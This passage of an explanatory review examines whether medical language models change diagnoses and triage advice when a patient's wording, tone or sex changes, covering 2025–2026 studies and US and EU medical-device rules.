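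Yang and colleagues then re-examined *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025), a related benchmark that shares authors with the June 2025 study. For each altered message, they made a harmless rewording that changed about the same share of the text. The original alteration had a significantly larger effect than the rewording in only five of 120 comparisons on two older Llama models, all five involving colourful language on the smaller model. Compared with random variation alone, 14 of 24 combinations of change, question and model showed an effect, but in 12 of those 14 the effect did not exceed that of rewording.

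This weakens the claim that the models treated women differently because they were women, but it does not make the models look more stable. If harmless rewording changes the advice as much as swapping the patient's sex does, every patient has reason to worry. The evidence against a sex effect is also limited, because the benchmark had only 100 cases and some of the "harmless" rewordings may have changed the meaning.

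### Results for models of 2026

The most recent test is much more reassuring. Xia (2026), in *Patient Register Does Not Alter Clinical AI Diagnosis*, took 400 cases from a Shanghai hospital and wrote each in six styles: neutral, very polite, poorly educated, anxious, dialectal and medically precise. Each model received every version three times, in Chinese and in English. In Chinese, diagnostic accuracy across the six styles ranged from 97.9 to 99.1 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra, from 97.5 to 98.2 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 and from 96.7 to 97.8 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon. The English results were equally steady.

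Xia also set a limit in advance: a change of style could lower the similarity between two answers by no more than 0.05. Repeated answers to the same message had an average similarity of 0.640, and a change of style lowered this by at most 0.016. The tiny drop was probably real for three of the five styles.

These similarity scores count shared words or pairs of characters, so adding "not" before "go to hospital" would barely change them. The accuracy figures are stronger evidence, but they cover only the diagnosis. Xia compared the next steps and danger signs in the answers only by word overlap. With accuracy near 98 percent, most of the cases were probably easy, and a small change in wording is unlikely to reverse the diagnosis in an easy case.

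Recommendations seem to be less stable when the decision is close. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the health service that OpenAI launched in January 2026. In some versions of each case, the patient mentioned that family or friends had played down the symptoms. In cases where doctors considered two neighbouring levels of urgency reasonable, this remark raised the share of shifted recommendations from 3.3 to 13.3 percent. It had no significant effect in clear cases. The patient's race and sex had no significant effect either, although the study was too small to rule out important differences.

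The form of the answer can matter more than the wording of the message. Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested six models from early 2026, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on how urgently patients needed care. The models were right in 81.8 percent of cases in the original exam-like format. When the messages were rewritten in a patient's style, the models scored 78.7 percent with free-text answers and 84.4 percent with a choice of four letters. In a separate asthma case, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in all 25 free-text answers but never when it had to pick a letter. Two tests of the same model can therefore give different results because their answer formats differ.

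Smaller models, which a hospital can run on its own computers, do worse. *Same Illness, Different Voice* (Singh, Deka and Chennareddy, 2026) tested 12 open models on 1,000 exam cases retold as patients might tell them. The models made 26 percent more errors on the retellings than on clinical versions of the same cases. In one case, the patient denied having hallucinations ("I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there"), but eight of 11 models chose a form of dementia that typically causes them. The retellings were more than twice as long as the clinical versions and often added details, so the wording may not be the only cause of the extra errors.

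Telling the models to ignore the patient's manner of speaking hardly helped. Having the same model first rewrite the account as a clinical summary, then answer from the summary alone, halved the loss of accuracy. But the summaries sometimes included plausible details that the patient had not given, and the model could not detect these errors when answering because its input no longer included the patient's own words.

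In a conversation, the patient's wording affects the model's next question and therefore the information it receives. Xia suggests this is one reason a 2026 study by Omar and colleagues found that style changed the advice in conversations. In simulated consultations, *MedRoundsQA* (2026) found that patients with little education received markedly fewer correct diagnoses, while emotional tone had only a modest effect. A test that submits a complete record once cannot detect this problem, so Xia's results should not reassure anyone about chatbots that interview patients.

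### When tone and sex are evidence

Doctors listen to how patients speak because it can convey medical information. Someone who writes "I think I have a rash" may be unsure. Fear in a message can be a sign of severe pain, and suddenly garbled typing can be a sign of a stroke. A model that ignored these signs would be more stable but would give worse advice.

A patient's sex can also affect the correct advice for conditions that both men and women get. One example message in the June 2025 study is about when somebody with a possible heart-rhythm disorder needs medicine to prevent a stroke. Women get an extra point on a widely used score for that decision, so swapping the patient's sex could change the correct answer.

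In *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage*, Wong (2026) gave three models the same description of headache, blurred vision and nausea, varying only the patient's age and sex. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent 97 percent of 25-year-old men to an emergency room but only 7 percent of women of the same age. At 65 there was no difference between men and women. For the young women, the model settled on a disorder of raised pressure around the brain that is five to nine times as common in women. The diagnosis is sensible, but Wong argues that it does not justify less urgency, because the disorder can cause permanent blindness. It is hard to judge whether the model's advice was wrong, partly because Wong did not ask doctors what they would have advised.

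For *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), a follow-up to the June 2025 study, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues had ten physicians judge original and altered messages. No physician saw two versions of the same case. The team kept only the cases in which the physicians' majority advice stayed the same after the changes. In these cases, GPT-4o was 3.6 points less accurate on the altered messages than on the originals, and a small version of DeepSeek-R1 was 14.2 points less accurate. Random variation cannot easily explain these losses, because it affects answers to the original messages just as much.

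The physicians' accuracy changed by only 0.8 points, though partly because of how the team chose the cases. The study also does not compare the altered messages with harmless rewordings, and its models are old. Still, the physicians' results are a good answer to the objection that a change in tone could justify different advice. If physicians give the same advice for both versions, the tone probably contained nothing that should have changed the model's advice. The objection is weak for changes to spaces and capital letters even without this evidence.

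### What medical-device rules require

In both the US and the EU, whether software is a medical device depends mainly on its intended purpose. A program that its maker offers for diagnosing disease or choosing treatment is usually a device. EU law requires such software to perform repeatably and reliably in its intended use, and an outside body must normally assess it before sale. The AI Act as adopted listed medical devices in section A of Annex I, so the robustness requirement in Article 15 should apply to them from August 2028 under the revised timetable. US law requires makers to validate device software and, for riskier types, to submit evidence to the FDA before selling it. Neither US nor EU legislation specifies a test with reworded messages or limits how often rewording may change the advice.

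General-purpose chatbots mostly fall outside these rules because their makers do not offer them for diagnosis or treatment. General wellness apps also mostly fall outside them. US law excludes some software that advises health professionals, if they can review the basis of each recommendation themselves. This exclusion does not cover advice given directly to patients. A disclaimer alone does not exempt a product in the US, because the FDA can also consider the product's design and how its maker promotes it.

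Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that consumer chatbots act as triage tools despite their disclaimers, and suggest that they may need safety evaluation before release, as medical devices do. A useful requirement would specify the permitted changes in wording, have clinicians check the altered messages, and count harmful reversals separately from harmless ones. For example, a regulator might require that fewer than one in 1,000 correct recommendations to seek emergency care change to "stay at home" after a permitted change in wording. Showing this with 95 percent confidence would take about 3,000 different emergency cases with no such reversals, several times as many as Xia used.
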